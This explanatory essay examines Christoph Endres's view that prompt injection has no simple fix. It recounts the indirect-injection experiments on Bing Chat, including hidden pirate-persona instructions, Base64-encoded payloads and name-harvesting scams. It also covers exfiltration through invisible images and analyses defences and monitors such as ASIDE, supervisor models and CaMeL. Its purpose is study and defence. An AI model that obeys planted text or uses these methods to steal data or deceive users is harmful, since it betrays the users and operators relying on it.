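# Christoph Endres's position that prompt injection has no simple fix

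## Who is Christoph Endres, and what did he and his colleagues find?

Christoph Endres is a German computer scientist and the managing director of sequire technology, a security company in Saarbrücken. With five colleagues, he wrote the 2023 paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, a way of taking over an AI chatbot by placing instructions in a web page, email or document that the chatbot will later read. The attack targets the chatbot's large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that can answer questions and follow instructions by continuing the text it receives. In *Gezieltes Kompromittiern von Sprachmodellen* (roughly, "targeted compromise of language models"), Endres (2024) calls such models inherently insecure and sees no effective countermeasure.

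Christoph Endres, born in 1971, spent almost twenty years in AI research, according to his contributor's note in Groß and Staff's *KI-Revolution der Arbeitswelt*, a German book on AI at work for managers and personnel departments. *PRESTK* (Endres, 2012), his doctoral thesis at Saarland University, dealt with presenting messages and entertainment to drivers in a way that suits the driving situation. Endres, Feld and Müller also suggested a markup language for labelling how much mental effort displayed information demands, in *Proposing a Meta-Language for Specifying Presentation Complexity* (2012). He then moved into cybersecurity, co-founded sequire technology and has managed it since 2021, according to *Talk with Dr. Christoph Endres* (2024), a notice from the Center for European Research in Trusted AI (CERTAIN).

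### How a stranger's text reaches the model

For each answer a chatbot gives, the developer's software assembles a text called the model's context. It contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and any material the software has retrieved.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues built a test application for their experiments in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In it, the developer writes an opening prompt that describes the available tools, such as web search or email, and tells the model to check whether a request needs one of them. The user then asks a question. If the model's output calls for a search, the software runs it and adds the results to the context, and the model continues. Other products fill the context differently. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot of 2023, could read the page open in the user's browser. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers,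 collects snippets from files they have recently visited.

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's context that makes the model act against the wishes of its developer or user. In direct prompt injection, the user types this text. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, used this method to make Bing Chat reveal its confidential opening instructions, including its internal codename, Sydney. The harm to others is limited because the attacker is the user.

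In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read. Suppose a web page describes an old stone bridge, and its author adds a line, in white letters on a white background, saying that any summary of the page should state that the bridge is made of cheese. Human visitors won't notice the line, but a chatbot asked to summarize the page may describe a medieval bridge made of cheese. This can happen even though the page's author has no access to the chatbot and the user has done nothing unusual.

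An attacker could use the same mechanism for fraud by replacing the cheese with a request for a credit card number. Greshake and colleagues also describe ways to deliver the text without a web search: in an email to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, in a comment in a public code library, or in a snippet that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat.

### From a hypothesis to Bing Chat

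The work began in mid-February 2023. Koltermann (2023) describes it in *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered through successful cooperation*, written for CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Kai Greshake, who worked for sequire, and Endres approached researchers there with the hypothesis that applications with a built-in LLM were open to attack. Sahar Abdelnabi of CISPA recalls that the first experiments succeeded and that the group wrote up its initial investigation within a week. Endres credits the discovery to Greshake and says they had found the right people at CISPA "only a few hours after Kai's discovery". The paper lists Greshake and Abdelnabi as equal contributors and does not break down the work of the other four, so Endres's share in the experiments is unknown. The evidence supports calling him a co-author who helped bring the group together, but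 not the discoverer.

The February version tested the attack on mock applications that the team had built before products like Bing Chat came out. Greshake told Vice for *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* that the team gained access to Bing's chatbot after releasing that version and found that the attack worked there too. In one demonstration, a web page contained hidden instructions for the chatbot to talk like a pirate and find out the user's real name. Bing Chat replied in pirate dialect, apologising that the regular chatbot was offline. A revised paper with the Bing experiments followed in May, and later that year it won the best paper award at AISec, a workshop on AI and security.

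### What they tested, and on what

The mock application was a chat program running on OpenAI models, including GPT-4. It could search, open web addresses, read and send email, read an address book and store notes. These tools returned content that the team had prepared, so nothing reached a real website or mailbox. For Bing Chat, the team wrote instructions into HTML comments, which browsers do not display, in files on their own computers. They then opened the files in Microsoft's Edge browser with the chatbot running in the sidebar.

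| Attacker's aim | Where the team tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the user's real name and pass it on | Mock application and Bing Chat | Bing Chat could keep asking over several turns, then offer a link with the name inside it |
| Spread to other people's assistants | Mock application | The model read the address book and emailed the injected text onward |
| Give new orders later | Mock application | The model fetched fresh instructions from a simulated attacker's server |
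| Survive a restart | Mock application | The injection returned once the user had the model read its stored notes |
| Falsify answers | Bing Chat | It denied that Albert Einstein won a Nobel Prize |
| Disable the service | Bing Chat | Slow background tasks often made it time out; orders not to search worked often, though not consistently |
| Distort code suggestions | GitHub Copilot | Possible, but much less effective inside larger programs |

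The most dramatic attacks, the email worm and the remote control, worked only in the mock application. It used a real model, which did follow the planted text, but the application around the model was simpler than any product. The Copilot attack was the weakest result on a real product. Because GitHub does not publish how it chooses snippets for the context, Greshake and colleagues left open whether the attack would be feasible in everyday use.

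The Bing results matter more, and two of them show gaps in the defences of the time. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known "jailbreak" (a prompt meant to switch off a model's restrictions), but it did not block the same kind of prompt when it arrived through a web page. Microsoft was evidently checking what users typed but not what the model read from web pages. The team also got an injection past Bing Chat by encoding it in Base64, which turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits, and adding little more than a short request to decode it.

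The team also found that an attacker has to write very little. In one session, the planted text instructed the model to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but gave no tactics. A team member, playing the user, asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans for that day. When told the user was a journalist, it asked which topics they covered and whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an "exclusive" website with a personal code.

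Greshake and colleagues did not measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal. They explain that the outcome of an open-ended conversation depends on what the user asks, how convincing the model is and whether the manipulation holds through later questions, and they left that study to others. They do report that their prompts often worked at the first attempt, and they left spelling mistakes in to show how little skill it took to write them. This gives an impression of how difficult the attacks were, but a company can't use it to work out how many of a thousand attacks would get through.

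The team also deliberately avoided testing the whole route on a live product, from a public page through Bing's search index to a stranger's screen, because a planted page could have reached other users. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins at that point, and they did not study whether real people would fall for the chatbot's persuasion. The paper therefore proves that the attack works on at least one widely used product, but not how often it works or on whom.

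### Disclosure and official reaction

Security researchers usually tell the vendor about a flaw before they tell the public, but Greshake, Endres and colleagues published their first paper before informing the vendors. In *Compromising LLMs*, the slides for their August 2023 talk at Black Hat, a large industry conference on IT security, they explain that the attacks were still speculative when the paper's first version appeared, and that they informed OpenAI, Microsoft and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) once they saw the attacks work on Bing. Endres's 2024 slides add that the team later informed Google. The slides also describe a September 2023 attack on Google's chatbot Bard, in which a shared document made Bard pass on data from the recipient's Google account.

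In the paper, Greshake and colleagues call it a "grey area" whether their finding counted as a new vulnerability, since people already knew that prompts could steer LLMs. The team had added a new way of delivering the prompts. Microsoft told Vice that it was taking action to protect customers and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. In August, Koltermann reported that the vendors had not yet been able to fix the problem fully.

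By the time of the Black Hat talk, the demonstrations had moved on to ChatGPT, and some of the examples came from another security researcher, Johann Rehberger. One attack needs no cooperation from the victim. The injected text makes the chatbot output an invisible image whose web address contains the stolen data. When the chat window tries to load the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server. According to the slides, an attacker in some cases needs about one percent of the context.

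The BSI warned about indirect prompt injection in July 2023, and Endres says the warning was based on the team's research. Koltermann adds that the agency advised companies to assess this risk explicitly before building LLMs into their applications, and to keep a human in charge of critical actions.

The other recognition Endres cites comes from OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, a non-profit organisation whose "top ten" lists of vulnerabilities the software industry uses as a reference. Its list for LLM applications ranks prompt injection, direct and indirect together, first. It still held that place in October 2025, when SE Radio's *Sourabh Satish on Prompt Injection* (2025) discussed the ranking. Endres writes that the ranking rests on his team's research and that Greshake belonged to the group that wrote the document. His colleague Masloh likewise claims in *Wege zur echten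 Resilienz* that sequire co-authored the list's first version. The team plausibly influenced the indirect half of the entry. But direct prompt injection was already known, and Greshake and colleagues cite earlier work on it, so the ranking also draws on other people's work.

### What Endres himself has put on record

The fullest statement of Endres's position is only the slide deck already mentioned, from a talk in Zweibrücken on 23 May 2024. Many of its some forty slides are screenshots and the rest are short bullet points, so the deck preserves his conclusions better than the reasons he may have given aloud.

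Some of the deck's wording also seems older than its date. On the closing slide, the team recalls speculating about a vulnerability "in February" and adds that they were right. The Black Hat slides from August 2023 end with the same two sentences, and readers then knew which February they meant. Endres updated the deck, adding the Bard attack for instance, but a given line may reflect what the group thought in 2023 rather than a new judgement of his.

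Besides the deck, there is the CERTAIN notice for a talk in Saarbrücken on 11 June 2024. It warns of a remote takeover of LLM applications "on a large scale", though Endres may not have written it. Koltermann's article quotes Endres on the cooperation with CISPA, not on the technical argument.

Endres also wrote a book chapter with Greshake on the risks of generative AI at work. His slides date the book, *KI-Revolution der Arbeitswelt*, to May 2023, but its second edition (Groß and Staff, 2026) dates the first to May 2024. Only the opening of the chapter is freely available, and it leaves out the part on countermeasures, which would matter most here. The opening sorts the dangers into three levels (misinformation and bias, direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection) and describes how an attacker can set a goal and leave the details to the model.

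Web searches turn up no talk or interview by Endres after June 2024. The deck refers readers to sequire's YouTube channel for current talks, so recordings may exist. The company's more recent slides are Masloh's, and Endres's name does not appear in them.

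## Why does he say the weakness lies in the model itself?

On the summary slide of his 2024 deck, Endres calls language models "inherently insecure". Under that verdict he lists three observations: the models carry out natural-language instructions very well, they do not distinguish instructions from information, and they do not distinguish safe sources from unsafe ones. On the next line, he adds that there are no effective countermeasures.

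He doesn't explain how these points are connected. Presumably the model's skill at following instructions makes an attack worthwhile, and the two missing distinctions make it possible, because if a model acts on any instruction in its context, anyone who can place text there can direct it.

Endres was more cautious in his 2023 paper with Greshake and colleagues. They wrote that adding retrieval to an LLM "blurs the line between data and instructions", so that processing a retrieved page becomes comparable to running a stranger's code, and they found a foolproof solution "hard to imagine" at the time. On his slide, Endres moves the fault from the application to the model and drops this qualification. This matters in practice because a developer can repair a faulty application, but a fault in the model affects every application built on it.

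### One sequence of tokens

Before a model processes its context, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a standard model, the word "send" gets the same embedding whether it appears in the developer's instructions or a stranger's email. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared collections of developers' opening instructions with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the model's vocabulary, 62 to 82 percent of the distinct tokens in the instructions also appeared in the messages.

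The model then computes the next token with the help of a mechanism called attention, which adds up information from all earlier positions in the sequence and gives each position a weight. Pant and colleagues split this sum by origin:

total = Σ (weight × value) over trusted positions + Σ (weight × value) over untrusted positions

The rest of the computation works from the total. A developer can't just set the untrusted part to zero, because the model then couldn't summarize a web page. In the stone bridge example, the facts about the bridge and the hidden line about cheese reach the answer by the same route.

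Chatbots do label where text comes from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes five roles: the developer's system instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning, its answers, and the output of tools such as web search. Markers in the text show where each role begins and ends. Training teaches the model to give tool output less authority than a user's request, so the markers do affect its output. But the markers are tokens too, and the model processes the text on both sides of them together. "It's just one big sheet of tokens," Cui says in MIT Technology Review's *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* (2026).

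### Why the database repair doesn't carry over

Security engineers know a similar mixture of commands and data from databases. The penetration tester Jens Liebchen works through the standard example in his lecture slides, *Hype(r) Hype(r)* (2026). A website checks a login by inserting whatever the visitor types into a query written in SQL, a database language:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'admin' AND password = 'INPUT'`

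If a visitor enters an ordinary wrong password, the database finds no matching record. In an SQL injection attack, the visitor might instead type `wrong' OR '1'='1`. The quotation mark after "wrong" ends the password early, and the database reads the rest as part of the query. It now looks for records where the name and password match, or where 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so the database returns records without a correct password.

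The repair is a prepared statement. The developer sends the query with a placeholder where the password belongs, and the database's parser determines the query's structure before the visitor's input arrives. The input can then only fill the placeholder. The database compares the whole input with the stored password, finds no match and refuses the login, without having to recognize the attack.

As Liebchen points out, an LLM has no parser that could do the same, because instructions and data are both just text. Even if a developer sends the instructions before the document, the model processes them as one sequence. The model itself interprets any requests in the text, including those in the document.

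For this reason, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), considers the comparison dangerous. Developers who know SQL injection may expect an equally clean fix for prompt injection, and he thinks there is a good chance that none will ever exist. He prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders can manipulate into using privileges they don't have themselves. Endres doesn't compare prompt injection to SQL injection in his slides, but his diagnosis is much the same.

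Ten days before Endres's talk in Zweibrücken, the security expert Bruce Schneier published a similar diagnosis on his blog, in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). He compared LLMs to the American telephone network of the 1960s, where callers could call for free by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone. The network carried control signals on the same line as voices. AT&T could change the tones or keep them secret, but new tricks kept working until a redesign in the 1980s moved the control signals to a separate channel.

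Schneier doubts that anyone can split today's LLMs in this way, because their usefulness depends on the input changing what they do. He shares Endres's view of the cause but expects that a researcher will someday separate the two paths.

### Do models really make no distinction?

Taken literally, Endres's second observation means that a command in a web page works as well as the same command from the user. A weaker reading is that models treat the two differently, but not reliably.

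The literal reading, that models make no distinction at all, doesn't fit the evidence. In a paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Ye and colleagues asked LLM agents (models that can use tools) to summarize web pages containing a hidden command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. They tested each of six OpenAI models on 100 pages. Five of the models attempted to send the file in 0 to 2 percent of cases, and the smallest open model, gpt-oss-20b, did so in 26 percent. If the literal reading were right, most of these attacks should have worked.

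But a model may resist an attack because it tracks that the command came from a web page, or because it learned in training that requests to upload secrets look suspicious. To tell these reasons apart, Ye and colleagues added a passage that imitated the style of the model's reasoning and justified the command. The attack's success rate rose to between 56 and 70 percent on all six models. The researchers also tested the method in ordinary chats with 313 harmful requests, where the success rate rose from at most 4 percent to between 17 and 52 percent on the GPT-5 models and to more than 80 percent on the other three.

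Style affected success much more than the quality of the argument did. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60 and 63 percent), but when another LLM rewrote the passages in ordinary language and kept their content, success fell from 61 to 10 percent.

Ye and colleagues then examined the internal activity of four open models. They put identical passages of neutral web text inside each of the five role markers and trained a simple classifier to guess the marker from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the markers' effects. They ran it on 200 conversations, once with correct markers and once with everything marked as tool output. If the models identified roles by the markers, the classifier should have labeled the users' messages as tool output in the second run.

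| Model | Average "user" score, correct marker | Average "user" score, tool marker | Average "tool" score, tool marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The false marker lowered the "user" score by only 3 to 12 points. These scores alone would be weak evidence, because a classifier trained on neutral text might misjudge text with a strong style, but they also predict what the models do. In 1,000 further attempts to steal a file, Ye and colleagues varied the text around the command, for example by claiming that it came from the user. The attack succeeded in 2 percent of attempts in the group with the lowest "user" scores and 70 percent in the group with the highest.

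Other work also supports the weaker reading. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) reports that after several layers of processing, a classifier can tell instructions from data fairly reliably from the internal activity of even a conventional model. The distinction exists inside the model, but it doesn't reliably control the output. The paper cites an earlier study in which none of the tested models reliably separated instructions from data. Two of Endres's 2023 co-authors, Sahar Abdelnabi and Mario Fritz, helped write that study.

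The ICML paper mainly argues that LLMs identify roles by cues an attacker can fake, and that training on known attacks doesn't change this. That is narrower than the message MIT Technology Review took from it, that no one can make LLMs fully secure. Ye and colleagues don't prove that better training or design must fail, and they list how to achieve a clean separation as an open question. They examined the internals of only four models, none with more than about 120 billion parameters. Ye told the magazine that there is "a real probability" that the problem is unsolvable, a much weaker claim than the magazine's opening sentence.

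In the same article, Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, praises the paper but notes that leading models are now much harder to inject. He doubts that this will be enough for highly sensitive uses. Both points fit the weaker reading, that models make the distinction badly. This is still a serious security problem, because attackers choose their own wording and can try again, but models might learn to make the distinction better.

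### From "one channel" to "no fix"

A single channel therefore rules out a fix only if neither training nor a new architecture can enforce the boundary. Endres doesn't state or defend this premise on his slide. Schneier and Barath Raghavan share his pessimism but are inconsistent about the premise. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), they call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but in the next paragraph they write that nobody knows whether an LLM with a single channel for commands and untrusted input could be made immune.

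Pant and colleagues try to prove the part about training. Their theorem covers models that process trusted and untrusted text together, with no fixed barrier between them. They require a model's decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, to stay the same when someone merely rewords or re-encodes untrusted content.

Their proof begins with the difficulty of telling trusted text from untrusted text. Suppose an observer sees only the model's internal numbers and has to guess which kind of text they come from, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two distributions of numbers differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best observer is wrong 5 percent of the time. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the distributions overlap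 somewhat in the model's deeper layers.

They then use the attention sum to show that untrusted text enters the computation behind the model's decisions. Finally, they note that training can't guarantee the right decision for every wording, because it covers a finite number of wordings and an attacker can always write more.

That conclusion is correct, but it applies to almost anything a machine learns from examples. The model may also handle the new wordings correctly without a guarantee, yet in their last step Pant and colleagues go from "training does not guarantee the property" to "the property fails". And the property isn't quite resistance to prompt injection, because a model that followed every planted command, however worded, would satisfy it.

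*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a different limit, for software that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. If the software leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must let through unchanged at least one prompt on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Under further conditions, some unsafe prompts get through as well. The proof does not necessarily apply to a filter that rejects suspicious prompts outright, because such a filter may treat two nearly identical prompts completely differently.

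Neither result rules out a new architecture. Pant and colleagues exempt models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, models with hard barriers inside the attention mechanism, and systems in which an outside program decides whether to use a tool. Their theorem, even if one accepts it in full, therefore supports only the claim that training alone can't guarantee protection, not the claim that no fix exists.

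### Can the boundary be built in?

Zverev and colleagues have the best reply so far. Their method, ASIDE, gives every token two embeddings, one for use in instructions and one for use in data. The data embedding is the ordinary one rotated, with each pair of numbers (x, y) turned into (−y, x). The application decides which text is data, so an email program can apply the rotation to every incoming message. An attacker can write any words in the email, including fake role markers, but can't stop the program from rotating their tokens.

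The researchers applied ASIDE to six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, with no attacks among them. To measure how well the models separated instructions from data, they inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. The ASIDE versions scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than conventional versions of the same models, with little loss of usefulness in most cases.

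The average attack success rate also fell, from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one benchmark of indirect prompt injection in text and from 45.6 to 28.1 percent on another. The gains were uneven, and the ASIDE version did slightly worse on a few combinations of model and benchmark. But the rotation itself seems to help. When Zverev and colleagues gave the planted instructions ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones, an ASIDE model carried them out almost twice as often.

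This is good evidence against the idea that the lack of separation is an unchangeable property of language models, but it doesn't yet amount to a prepared statement. A database both labels the visitor's input as data and makes it impossible to run that input as a command. ASIDE guarantees only the label, and the model still has to learn from examples what the label means. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE as the kind of separation their theorem requires, which seems too generous given how many attacks still succeed. The benchmarks also predate ASIDE, so they don't show how well it would resist attacks designed specifically for it.

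General-purpose assistants pose a further difficulty. Zverev and colleagues tested single exchanges in which the application knows beforehand which text is data. But a user may well ask an assistant to follow the installation guide on a web page, or to do what a colleague's email requests. The guide or email is then both data and instructions, and how far the model should follow it depends on what the user meant.

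## Which countermeasures does he consider partial, and what does he propose?

Near the end of his 2024 deck, Endres asks "Can we prevent indirect prompt injection?" and lists five measures: begging, retraining, segmenting, a supervisor LLM, and sandboxing or securing the APIs (the interfaces through which a model reaches other software). He doesn't comment on any of them, but four slides later he writes that there are no effective countermeasures, so he evidently considers all five insufficient. The reasons have to come from his joint work with Greshake and from later research.

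In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks to each one. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. Some of these defences target jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. The attackers also had plenty of computing power, so the rates show whether a determined attacker can break a defence, not how often it fails in everyday use.

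### Begging

Begging presumably means asking the model to ignore injected text. For example, the developer might tell the model in the opening prompt not to follow instructions it finds in documents. This takes almost no effort and stops some clumsy attacks. But the model receives this request in the same sequence of tokens as the attacker's text, and nothing forces it to give the request priority.

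A stronger version repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this raised the share of tasks GPT-4o completed under attack from 61 to 70 percent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office work with material that contains planted instructions. In *CapLite* (2026), which covers small models, 969 of 7,432 attacks (13 percent) still got past the repeated request. When Nasr and colleagues tested this defence, AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as rarely as 1 percent of the time, but their adapted attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

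### Retraining

Developers can also train the model to rank its sources, with the developer's instructions above the user's and both above anything a tool returns. They generate conversations in which these sources conflict and reward the model for following the higher-ranked one. This makes models more robust, according to the review of earlier work in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026).

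In their 2023 paper, Endres and his co-authors compared vendors' efforts against jailbreaks to a game of whack-a-mole, in which each fix leaves room for the next attack. In *Der Feind im Large Language Modell*, a talk for the German research network's security team, Kohlrausch and Keil (2026) call retraining the best protection available, but say that it often makes the model worse at other tasks and that fundamental protection isn't possible at present.

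The adapted attacks worked as well here as against begging. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had let through 2 percent of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate to 96 percent. The newest commercial models seem much harder to attack. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that attacks on the company's latest models succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average without additional safeguards, though the testers had optimised their attacks against an older model.

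### Segmenting

Endres doesn't define segmenting, but he presumably means that the application separates trusted from untrusted text before the model processes them. In the simplest form, called spotlighting, the software puts markers around one kind of text or encodes it, and the prompt explains what the marking means. This helps a model that would otherwise lose track of where a document begins. But the model still has to act on the marking, and the adapted attacks also beat spotlighting more than 95 percent of the time.

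A stronger form builds the separation into the embeddings, so an attacker can't forge it by typing a marker. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists such segment embeddings among the current methods for making models respect the ranking of their sources. ASIDE, a similar method that rotates the embeddings of untrusted text, reduced attacks but didn't stop them.

### A supervisor LLM, and filters

A filter inspects text before the model reads it. BSI's July 2023 warning, *Indirect Prompt Injections*, says that filters can block known attacks but struggle to detect variations. Endres and his co-authors had described in their paper how a filter that understands instructions well enough to recognize a disguised attack may fall for it, while a simpler filter may miss an encoded one.

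Filters also interfere with legitimate tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that, under attack, GPT-4o completed only 32 percent of its tasks with an injection detector, compared with 61 percent without one. The detector presumably discarded material that the tasks required. Nasr and colleagues bypassed three of the four detectors they tested more than 90 percent of the time, and the fourth 71 percent of the time.

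A supervisor LLM can avoid part of the dilemma by checking what the agent does instead of what it reads. The 2023 paper had already suggested a supervisor that doesn't take in the retrieved text, and Anthropic now runs one in Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the supervisor receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the files, the web pages or the agent's own explanations. If a file tells the agent to upload the user's passwords to some address "for validation", the supervisor doesn't read that excuse. It blocks the upload because the user didn't ask for it.

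In Anthropic's tests, this supervisor missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and mistakenly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's wishes. In most of those cases, it detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to.

A supervisor that checks actions can't help when the attacker only wants a false answer. If a hidden line makes a chatbot say that a stone bridge is made of cheese, there is no action to block. The 2023 paper also predicted that a supervisor would catch some scams but perhaps not disinformation.

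### Sandboxing and securing the interfaces

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Securing the APIs means limiting what the agent can request from other software. Like a supervisor that checks actions, these limits still work after an injection has succeeded, but they don't depend on a model's judgement. For example, an agent without access to a mailbox can't leak its contents, even if a web page contains instructions to do so.

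A sandbox does not prevent misuse of the actions it allows. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the example of a sandbox that permits email, where an injected instruction can make the agent send confidential data in a message that looks normal. Anthropic also points out that someone has to configure every new capability, and that any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

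A stricter approach is to build agents that can do only certain kinds of tasks. Researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations published a set of such designs in 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison presents them on his blog (Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). The researchers give up general-purpose agents in exchange for security.

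### An "operating system" for language models

Endres calls his own approach an LLM "operating system". He argues that developers should embed a language model in a security context rather than run it as a single block with privileged rights. He borrows three concepts from operating systems and adds taint tracking. His slides contain only the names of these concepts, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

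| Concept | In ordinary computing | Around a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Rights management | Each program gets access only to what it needs | The part that reads email has no right to send it |
| Process separation | One program can't change another's memory | The part that reads web pages can't rewrite the plan |
| Hypervisor | A layer of software controls several virtual computers | An ordinary program checks what the models request |
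| Taint tracking | Software marks untrusted data and whatever comes from it | Text from a stranger's email stays marked, and rules restrict its use |

The first two amount to privilege separation, which limits the harm an attacker can do by taking over one part. Endres says the challenge is to balance cost, risk and usefulness. He also says a solution is being worked on, but gives no design, test results or date.

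Endres promises a better solution on the same slide on which he denies that effective countermeasures exist. The two statements are compatible if "countermeasure" means something that prevents the injection, as the question above his list suggests. The operating system limits what happens after a model follows planted text, but doesn't stop the model from following it. Endres doesn't draw this distinction himself, though without it the two statements contradict each other.

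In the 2023 Black Hat slides, Greshake and colleagues made a claim that is harder to defend: "There is no mitigation, and there can be no mitigation." Limiting the harm is mitigation in the usual sense of the word. The slides don't contain the operating-system proposal, and in his 2024 summary Endres no longer claims that a remedy is impossible.

### How it would handle a malicious email

Suppose an assistant can read a user's mail and files and can send messages. The user asks for a summary of an email from a supplier. A hidden line in the email tells the assistant to send the latest contract to an outside address. A simple version of Endres's system might work like this:

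1. The software fetches the email and marks it as untrusted.
2. The model reads it. From now on, the software treats everything the model produces in this session as tainted, because nobody can tell which parts the email influenced.
3. The model follows the hidden line, opens the contract and asks to send it.
4. A program outside the model sees a tainted session and an outside recipient, and refuses.
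5. The user receives the summary, but the contract stays where it is.

A rule that blocks outgoing data can prevent theft even when an injection succeeds, but it has to cover every route out, including invisible images that can carry data to an attacker's server. The summary the system produces may still be false.

The rule also blocks honest requests, such as when the user asks the assistant to answer the supplier. A developer could taint only the pieces of text that depend on the email, but this is difficult with a language model. Cai and Wen (2026) explain in *Ghost in the Agent* that untrusted text can influence an agent without being copied, because the model may reword it, base a decision on it or store it in memory for a later session. More precise tracking also takes time. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the delay as substantial for several current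 methods, which makes them impractical where an agent has to respond quickly.

### CaMeL: a similar design with test results

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, combines most of what Endres lists. It builds on a design with two language models that Willison proposed in April 2023, a year before Endres's talk. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains CaMeL using the example of a user who wants to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

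A "privileged" LLM sees only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address, and sends the reminder. A "quarantined" LLM, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. Ordinary software runs the program and records that the address came from an untrusted source. Before sending anything, the software checks a policy. If Bob's address is already known and trusted, it sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user.

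A hidden line about a contract achieves nothing here, because no step of the program sends a contract. The attacker can at most pass off a false address as Bob's, which the policy is meant to catch. The guarantee, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) state it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, is that untrusted data may affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new one. This holds for any wording of the attack, whereas begging, retraining, segmenting and a supervisor LLM offer no such guarantee.

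CaMeL's protection makes agents less useful. It completed 67 percent of the tasks on AgentDojo, according to Tallam and Miller, who blame many of the failures on treating all untrusted input as equally risky. The design is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planning model isn't allowed to see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a plan with branches for everything that might appear. Their agent kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

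CaMeL also leaves several gaps:

- **False answers.** CaMeL controls actions but doesn't check the text the user reads, as Tallam and Miller point out. The summary can still contain a lie or a request to forward a file.
- **Choices within the plan.** Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice into an advertisement. The agent's plan included closing such notices, so it clicked and landed on the attacker's site.
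- **Indirect signals.** If a program repeats a harmless web request as many times as a secret number requires, anyone who can see the server's log learns the number.
- **Several agents.** One agent may pass text from a database to another as part of an instruction, and the second agent then trusts it. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on a group of agents that each ran CaMeL. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with it, and never once they had extended the tracking across agents.
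- **Instructions from outside.** The planning model can't read an installation guide on a web page, so it can't plan the steps the guide describes.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison reports that CaMeL's developers ask whether prompt injection is now solved and answer "No". Still, CaMeL is good evidence for the approach Endres proposed. It shows that software around an unreliable model can enforce strict limits, and that his triangle of cost, risk and usefulness describes a real trade-off.

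### Human approval

Endres's list doesn't include human approval, although the BSI had recommended it for critical actions in its 2023 warning. The agency also noted that a manipulated chatbot may persuade the user to approve a malicious action.

Approval also takes time. In a 2026 talk for sequire, Endres's colleague Masloh said that more efficiency means fewer humans in the loop and less oversight.

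People who are asked to approve an AI agent's actions soon stop paying attention. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic supervisor blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

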